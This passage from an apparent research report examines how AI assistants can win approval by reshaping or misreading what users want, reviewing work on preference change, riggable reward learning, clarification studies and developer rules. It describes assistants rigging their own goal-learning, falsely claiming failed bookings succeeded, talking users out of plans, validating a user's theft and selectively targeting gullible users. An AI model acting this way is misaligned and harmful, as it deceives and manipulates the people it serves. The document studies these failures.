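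Her first request doesn't settle the matter either, because some people discover that a diet was making them miserable and are right to drop it. In a similar, well-known case from Parfit, a young Russian idealist who expects to inherit land signs a document that will give it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her to when he is older. Readers disagree about whether the older man can release her from that promise.

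In Parfit's story, the Russian's ideals fade with age, whereas the assistant Alice had asked to guard her commitment wore it down, and the developers then count her satisfaction in the assistant's favour. That is a reason to discount Alice's later approval but not the Russian's. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles this kind of consideration badly. Its reward functions can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, but Alice's original request concerned such a change, because she was asking the assistant not to go along with a later self.

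### Eight candidate judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose once it is clear that users change.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step, judging that step | Satisfaction as it happens | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user at the end, judging everything | Being approved of afterwards | Any influence pays if it wins her over by the end |
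| Initial reward | The user at the start, judging everything | Serving her original wants | It locks in a bad start, and can still change her, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have become without the system | Serving those selves | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step | Satisfaction, provided her wants develop as they would have without the system | It rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
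| Myopic reward | The user now, judging the next step only | Immediate satisfaction | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody picks as correct | Meeting that standard | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Improvements on inaction that no self would reject | A single objecting self has a veto, so often only inaction passes |

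Final reward is the worst of these objectives for Bob. His final self is a conspiracy theorist who scores even the first exposure at +100, so the system is rewarded for converting him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF for chat assistants resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or impressed them. Judgements made in hindsight would be better informed, but the assistant would also have had more time to influence the person judging.

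Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires that every reachable $\theta$ rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that no other improves on for every reachable $\theta$. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies, but the founder may have a better option. An assistant that sent her both a polished plan and a page of likely objections could satisfy her on Friday and on Sunday, unless she might become someone so upset by criticism that she would rather have had no help at all.

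These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The failures occur even though Carroll and colleagues give the designer perfect knowledge of every user's reward functions and how they change, so more data about Bob or Alice would not remove them. The paper ends with a trade-off between doing only what is unambiguously good, which may be very little, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

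### When a system learns its goal while pursuing it

The assistant can also affect what it learns about the user's wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that asks people what its goal should be while pursuing that goal. Its running example is a child choosing between two careers. Banking gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and medicine gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. The child will ask one parent and accept the answer as final.

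Let $\rho$ be the learning process, which assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues call it *uninfluenceable* if it only ever discovers facts that the agent didn't create. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that links each possible environment $\mu$ to reward functions, so that all the learning consists of working out which environment the agent is in:

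$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ holds the agent's initial beliefs about the environment. If the parents are certain to agree, the child's process passes this test, since asking either of them reveals the same fact.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. It requires only that the agent can't shift the outcome on average. Write $e_\rho(h)$ for the average of the possible reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value

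$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent might follow. A process that fails this test is *riggable*. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Its goal is for the side it plays to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that its goal becomes a win for its opponent. Each goal still comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

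A riggable process can even make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. An agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward on every possible goal in this way.

The founder's assistant has a similar choice of questions. It could ask "Shall I make this shine?", and she would probably say yes. Or it could ask where she expects investors to push back, and she would start listing her worries. If the assistant can predict both answers, it chooses its own task by choosing the question, and she would truthfully confirm either task.

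Armstrong and colleagues ran experiments on a grid of twelve squares. The agent can collect money to the north or a stethoscope to the south, which represent two careers, and each move costs 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be the right goal. The experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. They compared a standard agent, which learns from whichever parent it asks first, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

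| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
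| Either answer, but always the same one | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent already predicts this. Asking would commit the agent to that career, which is the less rewarding one. If it doesn't ask, the banker's goal keeps half the weight, so the agent chooses banking for the money.

This formal result comes closest to a system choosing the wrong reading, whereas the Bob and Alice examples are cases of changed wants. An assistant that could predict the founder's answer to "Do you want me to look for weaknesses?" would have the same reason not to ask. The result depends on an odd learning rule that counts an answer only once somebody has given it. A careful designer might avoid that rule, but user feedback can work in much the same way. A founder who has just said she wants criticism will probably mark the assistant down for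 sending polish, but she may not if the question never came up.

### What she would have approved had the assistant kept quiet

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with the example of an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now can write that goal itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that would have been there had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing one, because its own note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have held. In general, the designer picks a default policy, works out what the learning process would have concluded under it, and makes that conclusion the agent's goal. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

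For the business plan, developers would need to know what the founder would have approved on Sunday if the assistant had never mentioned investors. Nobody can observe that directly, but developers could estimate it across many users by having the assistant withhold the remark from a random half of 200 founders. Suppose 80 of the 100 who saw the remark later say they wanted polish, compared with 50 of the 100 who didn't see it. The remark then accounts for about 30 of the 80. The developers could subtract those 30 from the assistant's credit, though they couldn't tell which founders the remark had swayed.

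The remedy removes the system's reward for changing her mind, but it doesn't affect the approval she gave on Friday evening, before any remark. It also depends on the choice of default, because it protects whichever answer the default favors. The counterfactual agent did well on the grid because the experimenters had decided that the mother was right and had built a visit to her into the default policy.

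The remedy's biggest drawback is that it discounts the effect of good evidence as well as spin, since both reach the user through the assistant. Suppose the assistant finds a page on which Monday's investor explains that first meetings cover only the story and that the numbers come later. It shows the founder the page, and she sensibly decides that she needs polish. If the assistant had kept quiet, she would have gone on wanting the forecast attacked, so an assistant bound by the remedy spends the weekend attacking it.

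One could loosen it by asking what she would have wanted if she had found the investor's page herself. That seems to me to describe what we care about, but somebody must then decide which facts she should have found, a judgement the remedy was supposed to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues accept a version of this drawback. They say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging must settle a great deal in advance.

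### What fixes the meaning of a request

A question underlying all these proposals is what makes the founder's sentence a request for one thing and not another. Philosophers have offered at least three kinds of answer, and these lead to different conclusions about whether the assistant has failed her by Sunday.

In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice argues that what a speaker means depends on the response she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. On this view, the founder asked for weaknesses when she typed the sentence, and nothing she says on Sunday can change that. She can make a new request, but the assistant has still failed at the old one. The definition of the intended reading at the start of this report follows this view.

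People's intentions are often less specific than this requires. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), one person asks another to show the children a game. The second teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." The complaint is fair even if the speaker never thought about dice when he gave the instruction. What he meant seems to include what he would have said if someone had raised the possibility. But the founder's answer to such a question might depend on who asked and how, especially if people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. A defender of Grice can reply that the founder was disposed on Friday to answer one way and not the other. That is plausible if she was dreading Monday's questions, but less so if she had only a vague sense that the plan wasn't ready.

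Another answer is reflective endorsement. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), proposes that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances. Railton was writing about what is good for people rather than what their words mean, but the test applies to both. The assistant fails if the founder's approval of the polish wouldn't pass this test. Alice would have to keep her endorsement after learning how and why the assistant had soothed her.

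David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises the most serious difficulty for this, which is that there may be no single fully informed point of view to consult. Learning what one life is like can change how a person responds to the next, so the order in which she learns things may matter, and some ways of living make sense from the inside only to someone who doesn't know the alternatives. If the founder would endorse polish after hearing the investor's view first, but reject it after hearing an accountant's first, "what she would endorse on reflection" doesn't pick out one answer. The test can also give answers that go well beyond the request. A fully informed founder might want to close the company, which isn't what she asked for.

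The remaining possibility is that a request gets its meaning during the exchange. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people arrange abstract figures, which one partner could describe to the other but not show. Speakers offered descriptions, listeners queried or amended them, and the pair moved on once both accepted one. On this model, "ready" may have had no settled meaning until the founder and the assistant worked one out. The assistant fails if it acts before she has had a real chance to correct it, or if it wins her acceptance with a claim it can't support. If she had that chance on Saturday and freely settled on polish, the assistant did not fail, even if she had something else in mind on Friday.

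In *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014), the philosopher Quill Kukla argues that listeners help determine what a speaker has done. Kukla describes a woman who manages a factory floor and has the authority to give orders. Her male workers treat her orders as requests, and Kukla argues that this turns them into requests. Kukla presents this as an injustice, but it also shows the danger of letting listeners' responses determine what a speaker has said. If an assistant takes every "get this ready" as a request for polish, and its millions of users never object, the words could come to mean polish, and the assistant's original misreading would no longer count as a misreading.

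I think the first view is right when the founder had a clear purpose, and her change of heart on Sunday should then count as a new request. If she had no clear purpose, her meaning has to come from the exchange, and reflective endorsement is a useful check on whether the assistant supplied that meaning fairly.

### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should interpret people, and both draw on all three ideas. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. It lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI regards this value as the foundation of the rest.

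The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on endorsement hacking. It rejects a model that follows instructions only literally, "optimizes for immediate approval", or privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise such points with her, for example if she is about to send an angry email. But it must not act on its forecast of her eventual decision as if she had already made it.

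According to thezvi, the Spec tells the model to cover the different possibilities when a request is ambiguous, if it can, and to check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. The founder would get either both the polish and the objections, or a question. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives another example, a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. It may not conclude that she wants a slanted perspective merely because it thinks she would like to hear one.

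The Spec also has a case much like Alice's. A user tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model checks with him before ordering it, unless he says he wants it despite the earlier instruction. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly. Under OpenAI's rule, Alice gets her fast food once she explicitly overrides her old request, even if the assistant's soothing helped bring about the override.

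Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should also attend to the goal behind a request, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. A user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it, but the case changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. The founder could reasonably rely on an assistant to fix her commas, but it is more doubtful that she would endorse relying on it to decide what investors care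 about.

These are statements of what the companies want, and OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised Spec. Training on such rules still requires a label of what each user meant. The rule about visible assumptions is easier to enforce because a grader can see from the text alone whether the assistant wrote "I've taken this as a request to improve the writing, and I haven't checked the forecast". A founder who reads that on Friday evening still has the weekend to check the forecast.

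## Experiments with ambiguous requests: what raters reward

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules allow assistants to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but assistants seldom do. Part of the reason may be that raters judge only the next reply, as Zhang and colleagues conjecture. The benefit of a clarifying question appears in the reply after that, which these raters never see.

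The full question in their football example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. A rater with soccer in mind would be content with Ronaldo, and one with no particular sport in mind might be content with either answer. Both would see a question about which sport they meant as a delay.

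### What preference training does to questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurements in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied three things people do to check that they understand each other: asking what something meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labelled the three behaviours in both the original messages and the replacements.

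GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these acts. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and the model did so in 0.6%. In the other two collections, the model never asked for clarification.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first on example conversations and then on preferences between answers, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Training on the examples made no clear difference. During preference training, the model agreed less and less with the humans about when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, and requests for clarification stayed below 1%. The result was clearer in the Archangel models, which other researchers had trained on human feedback. After preference training,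 their rate of these acts was 7% to 12% lower, depending on the method, and their agreement with humans was about 40% lower.

The preference data for Mistral may help explain why. In that data, 18.35% of losing answers included a question, compared with 13.77% of winning ones. The gap is small, the figures include questions of every kind, and the preferences are synthetic, so the Archangel result is better evidence about human raters.

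In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 23% of their messages to the AI systems, but in only 7% of their messages to a person. Both the AI assistants and the people playing assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, though the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. How often users had to correct the assistant or reword their request is therefore more informative than how often the assistant asked questions, since a low rate of questions is not a fault in itself.

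Misunderstandings also clustered. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message was a repair of this kind started at 12% and rose to 30% if their previous message had been one. An early failure may make later ones more likely, but a difficult request could equally cause them all.

The same team built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. A trained model predicted how each user would continue, and the prediction determined whether the assistant should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or answer directly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They handled 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the others, so their low score is mostly due to how rarely they asked. When the researchers added an instruction to ask whenever the predictor indicated that a question was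 needed, Llama 3.1 8B reached 54%. The predictor was only modestly better than chance across all conversations, but the benchmark includes only the requests it classified correctly with the most confidence.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models notice ambiguity, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google searches for which annotators had written out the possible readings. Most of the ten models, none more recent than GPT-4.1, recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. When given the questions without that instruction, they nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so asking for a judgement may have prompted some of the recognition. Recognising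 two readings also doesn't mean that a model knows which one the user meant. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards hiding the ambiguity, but they did not test this.

### Judging after the next turn

If raters undervalue clarifying questions because they can't see the rest of the conversation, developers could show it to them. Suppose ten people type the football question, six meaning soccer and four meaning American football, and each considers four possible replies. One reply asks whether to count sponsorship money. The user's answer still doesn't show which sport they meant, and the assistant goes with soccer.

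| Reply | People who like it best on sight | People with the right answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Names a soccer player | 6 | 6 |
| Names an American football player | 4 | 4 |
| Asks which sport | 0 | 10 |
| Asks whether to count sponsorship money | 0 | 6 |

Under ordinary rating, the soccer answer wins and the question about the sport gets no votes. Zhang and colleagues propose that each person answer the assistant's question and read its next message before judging. The question about the sport then wins because it serves the most people. The sponsorship question ties with the soccer answer, and ties go to the direct answer to discourage pointless questions.

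The experiment's training questions came mainly from a larger set of Google searches, each answered by up to five annotators. For each distinct answer, the researchers used a model to simulate a user who expected that answer and replied to the assistant's clarifying question. They trained three small open models to write clarifying questions, then trained them further on preferences between candidate questions. In one version, the preferences depended on whether the final answer matched what each user expected. In another, they came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary judgements of single replies.

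The test covered 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had an average of 3.7 answers each. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when an assistant gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
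| Always asks, preferences for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences after the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging after the next turn gained 4.4 to 5.6 points over ordinary preferences. But every model in the last three rows always asks a question, so the comparison shows that ordinary preferences are a poor guide to *which* question to ask. It does not test the paper's initial conjecture that raters prefer a presumptuous answer over a clarifying question.

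Some of the gain is also unrelated to how the model reads the question. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions rose from 31.0 to 38.3 when its training also included preferences judged after the next turn. The researchers gave the simulated user the expected answer, so its replies may have contained useful hints, even though they discarded any that contained the answer itself.

They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version scored 24.3 and asked in about 56% of cases. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be correct. That fits the reward, which favours clarifying questions that lead to right answers, whether or not the original request was ambiguous.

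Apart from its rule about ties, the scheme does not penalize asking a question. If 99 people in 100 meant soccer, asking which sport they meant would still win by 100 to 99, even though 99 people would have to answer a question that helped only one.

### Wrong guesses and needless questions

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, count needless questions as well as wrong guesses. They set the intended reading in advance by giving a simulated user a short list of preferences that together identify it. The user can reveal a preference only when the assistant asks about it or gets it wrong. If the assistant asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement.

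The researchers record three faults: incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question counts for less early on, when the assistant knows little. Its weight is

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1-r/n}}$$

where $I$ is the number of sensible readings, $n$ is the number of points on which the user has a preference, and $r$ is the number of those already settled. Suppose a manager asks about the performance of senior employees. The assistant needs to know how to measure performance, whether seniority means age or rank, and where to draw the line. With two options for each point there are eight readings. An irrelevant question counts as one eighth of a fault at the start, a quarter after one point is settled, half after two, and a whole fault once nothing remains to ask.

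Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since succeeded by newer models, and two open models. The tasks were AmbigQA questions, database queries and requests for charts. Without special instructions, all four models mostly guessed. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 incorrect assumptions per conversation, and only 32% of its conversations were free of all three faults, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4.6.

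The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 other instructions. These are its results on AmbigQA:

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Detailed advice based on past faults | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

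Telling the model to ask clarifying questions removed about two thirds of its wrong assumptions, but conversations more than doubled in length and fewer were free of faults. The model would establish what the user meant and then ask again in finer detail, or ask the user to confirm what it had already inferred correctly. But on the chart requests, where the options are narrower, the same instruction raised the share of faultless conversations from 20% to 30%. The detailed advice did best on all three kinds of task, though most conversations still had at least one fault.

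GPT-5.4's 32% is better than it looks, because it is about what a well-informed guesser would get. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, and weighted every reading equally. An assistant that always answers at once, and satisfies one reading per question, can therefore have a clean conversation in at most 31% of cases. The test shows that models guess, but it doesn't show that their guesses are bad for the people who actually ask.

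Coding agents face a harder version of the problem, because users often don't know what they have left out. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real exchanges between users and agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted something the project turned out to need. In their running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

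Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks like this, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the project. The opening instruction covered at most two of them. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these partial instructions than with full ones, even though they could submit four times and a simulated user described what had gone wrong after each failure. Asking the user what she wants helps little when she doesn't know that customers would pay twice. Because she didn't have the missing requirement in mind either, the agents aren't ignoring a reading she intended, but they are producing the kind of work that a user approves on delivery and later rejects in hindsight.

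### When a guess is the better reply

Users often want a guess, sometimes rightly. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) point out that one reading usually dominates. For example, "She's from Boston" seldom refers to Boston, Georgia. When they tested GPT-3 on ambiguous questions and counted every reading equally, its direct answers were right 23% of the time. The same answers scored 52% when the readings were weighted by the answers annotators had originally given, to reflect what people tend to mean.

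People also guess when instructions are ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) describes a building task in which one person follows another's instructions. When a phrase such as "the same thing" could refer to more than one object, builders rarely asked which was meant. They went ahead, which sometimes led to extra work later. Language models were more inclined to ask.

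Guessing can even get users to the right answer sooner. If the assistant assumes soccer, six of the ten people have their answer after one reply. The other four see Ronaldo's name, say they meant the NFL, and have theirs after two. That averages 1.4 replies, while asking first always takes two. Guessing works here because a fan of American football recognises the mistake at once, whereas the founder doesn't notice the mistake in her case until Monday, after the weekend she needed is gone. A question on Friday would take her little time to answer. Whether to ask therefore depends on how likely a wrong reading is, how much harm it would do, and whether the user would notice it in time to correct it.

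Deciding automatically when to ask a clarifying question is difficult. Zhang and Choi had a model simulate several ways the user might answer the question, and ask it only when the simulated answers varied widely. With questions allowed on 10% of inputs, this doubled the improvement from asking about a random 10%. Dutta and colleagues tried the method on GPT-5.4 and found slightly fewer faultless conversations on two of their three tasks than with no method. The spread of likely readings also doesn't measure how much a wrong guess would matter. Two founders' requests could be equally ambiguous when one founder is meeting her investors on Monday and the other is just tidying her files.

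A model can also respond without guessing or asking which reading the user meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has the model list the possible readings and answer each in a single response. For the football question, this adds one sentence and gives all ten people their answer immediately, so even a rater who judges the reply on first reading has reason to like it. It works less well for the founder if the assistant must write a long document for every reading.

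### Any reading, or the pleasing one

The evidence so far concerns whether assistants presume a reading. For endorsement hacking, approval must also pull them towards one reading over another.

Most of the experiments could not have detected a preference for the reading users will approve. An answer about soccer is no more flattering than one about American football, so users have no obvious reason to approve of one over the other. When Dutta and colleagues examined the models' errors, they found models defaulting to the most widely known option, such as the American version of a show over the British one, which suggests familiarity more than an attempt to please the user.

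The simulated users also reject every answer to the wrong reading, however attractive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, tells a model what its ambiguous question "actually meant" and has it judge whether the answer fits. That makes the model a good judge of whether the assistant found the intended reading. But the founder approved an answer to a different request because she liked it, and a simulated user that can't make this mistake doesn't show how often people do.

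Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) provide the nearest evidence in *Contextualized Evaluations*, which varied what raters knew about the user. They collected 1,881 requests that lacked useful context, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and generated plausible details about the user, such as high blood pressure. Human and model raters then compared answers, with or without seeing these details, and explained their choices. With the details, raters cited surface qualities such as style, tone and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and cited relevance and correctness more often.

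The extra details sometimes also changed which model's answers raters preferred. Model raters that saw only the request preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. Given the details and the same answers, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%. Human raters' preferences barely changed, favouring Gemini by 49% to 40% without the details and by 51% to 41% with them. They preferred GPT-4o only when the two models being rated had also received the details and written new answers.

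If the same tendency holds for the founder's request, a rater who has only her sentence will rely more on how the document reads, which favours the polished plan. But Malaviya and colleagues did not test that. Their details mostly describe the person asking or the kind of answer that person wants, and fewer than 2% of the requests they initially sampled had more than one meaning. The two answers in each comparison came from different models, and the researchers did not select them to represent different readings. A direct test would give people a purpose, show them equally good answers to the intended reading and to a more flattering one, and count how often they chose the answer to the flattering reading. None of these studies did this, and the size of that preference remains unknown.

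## Training experiments: approval rises while the user's goal is missed

The experiments on ambiguous requests do not establish how often people approve of work they did not mean to ask for. Training experiments can proceed without that figure because researchers build a known flaw into the approval and observe what an assistant learns from it. These experiments can show what a given kind of approval leads to, but not how common that kind of approval is.

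Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The assistant talked with users simulated by a model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the assistant to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated the process with the updated assistant and new users until the ratings levelled off.

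The users arrived with about 128,000 different opening situations, in four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the assistant learned | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it and leave out the consequences | Sycophancy |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, meal or event to book, with a tool that fails | To lie about success, talk the user out of booking, or ignore the failure | False answer, or an attempt to change a want |
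| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead | Changed decision |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Sycophancy |

Misbehaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model behaved well in almost every case outside the advice setting. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medication from work to buy more cards. She writes that she just needs someone to tell her it's okay. The trained assistant calls the theft a temporary loan and tells her it is proud of her. This is dangerous advice, but the assistant did not misread her, because she asked for reassurance.

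The advice setting comes closer to changing what someone wants. One user wonders whether online bingo is a safe way to relax after work and worries that it could lead to worse gambling. A second model estimates from the assistant's reply how likely this user is to try it. Users who go ahead have a good time, which raises their ratings for the rest of the conversation. In training, the assistant learned to omit the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. These users had no settled wish until the assistant helped form one, so the question is whether they would endorse it on reflection. The researchers acknowledge that such a pleasant outcome is unrealistic for a harmful choice.

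### The failed booking

The booking setting is the clearest example of a system learning to change what a user wants. In one conversation, a traveller planning a trip to Bali mentions being somewhat worried about the monkeys at the temples, then gives the dates. The assistant's flight search returns an error that the traveller can't see. An honest reply would report the error, but simulated users tended to rate such replies badly.

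The assistant learned three ways to avoid the bad rating. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking a user whether New York was a good idea given the weather. At other times it carried on as if it had never tried to book, perhaps by asking for more details.

The claim of success is false, but the remark about New York may be true, since the weather there can be awful. Like the remark about investors that won the founder's approval, it wins approval by making the user stop wanting what the assistant failed to provide.

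This evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not measure whether users stopped wanting to travel. They recorded the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label what the assistant wrote. They call the behaviour "gaming" because they think the assistant exploits flaws in how users give feedback, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. They say the mathematics could support either description. A plan to visit New York is a shallow want compared with a person's values, but the user had asked for help with it.

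The template for these conversations may have made steering easier to learn, because the tool's error message ended with an instruction not to suggest booking after an error. This discouraged an honest alternative, which was to report the error and offer to try again. The instruction was there both before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why the assistant learned to steer.

Training over longer conversations should, in theory, reward more influence. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory. The booking assistant also didn't need a long conversation, because it could cast doubt on a trip and get a good rating within two turns.

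### Finding the users who can be won over

Most people who tell a therapist they want to steal probably wouldn't give a thumbs-up to a reply that encouraged them. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the assistant for validating their harmful wishes, and the others rewarded sound advice. Notes on each user, similar to the memory some chatbots keep, described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

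Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage them and to treat the other 98% properly. This earns better ratings than encouraging everyone, which would lose points with most users. In a random sample of 100 conversations, about two would contain the harmful behaviour.

The word "gullible" in the notes might have revealed which users were gameable, so the researchers replaced it with an arbitrary cue. Users who liked red things were gameable, and users who liked blue things were not. The assistant learned this rule faster than the original one, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, and the assistant had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.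 In both versions, half the users were gameable, rather than 2%.

The same process could affect how an assistant interprets requests. Suppose that first-time founders usually reward polish and experienced founders usually reward criticism, whatever they meant by "ready". An assistant that remembers its users could learn to polish for the first group and criticise for the second. An experienced founder testing the assistant would see it correctly look for weaknesses, while a first-time founder who also wanted criticism would get smooth prose. Williams and colleagues did not test this, because every user in their experiments had one clear request.

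Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way than users. An assistant normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. It can infer much more about a user from their messages and history.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

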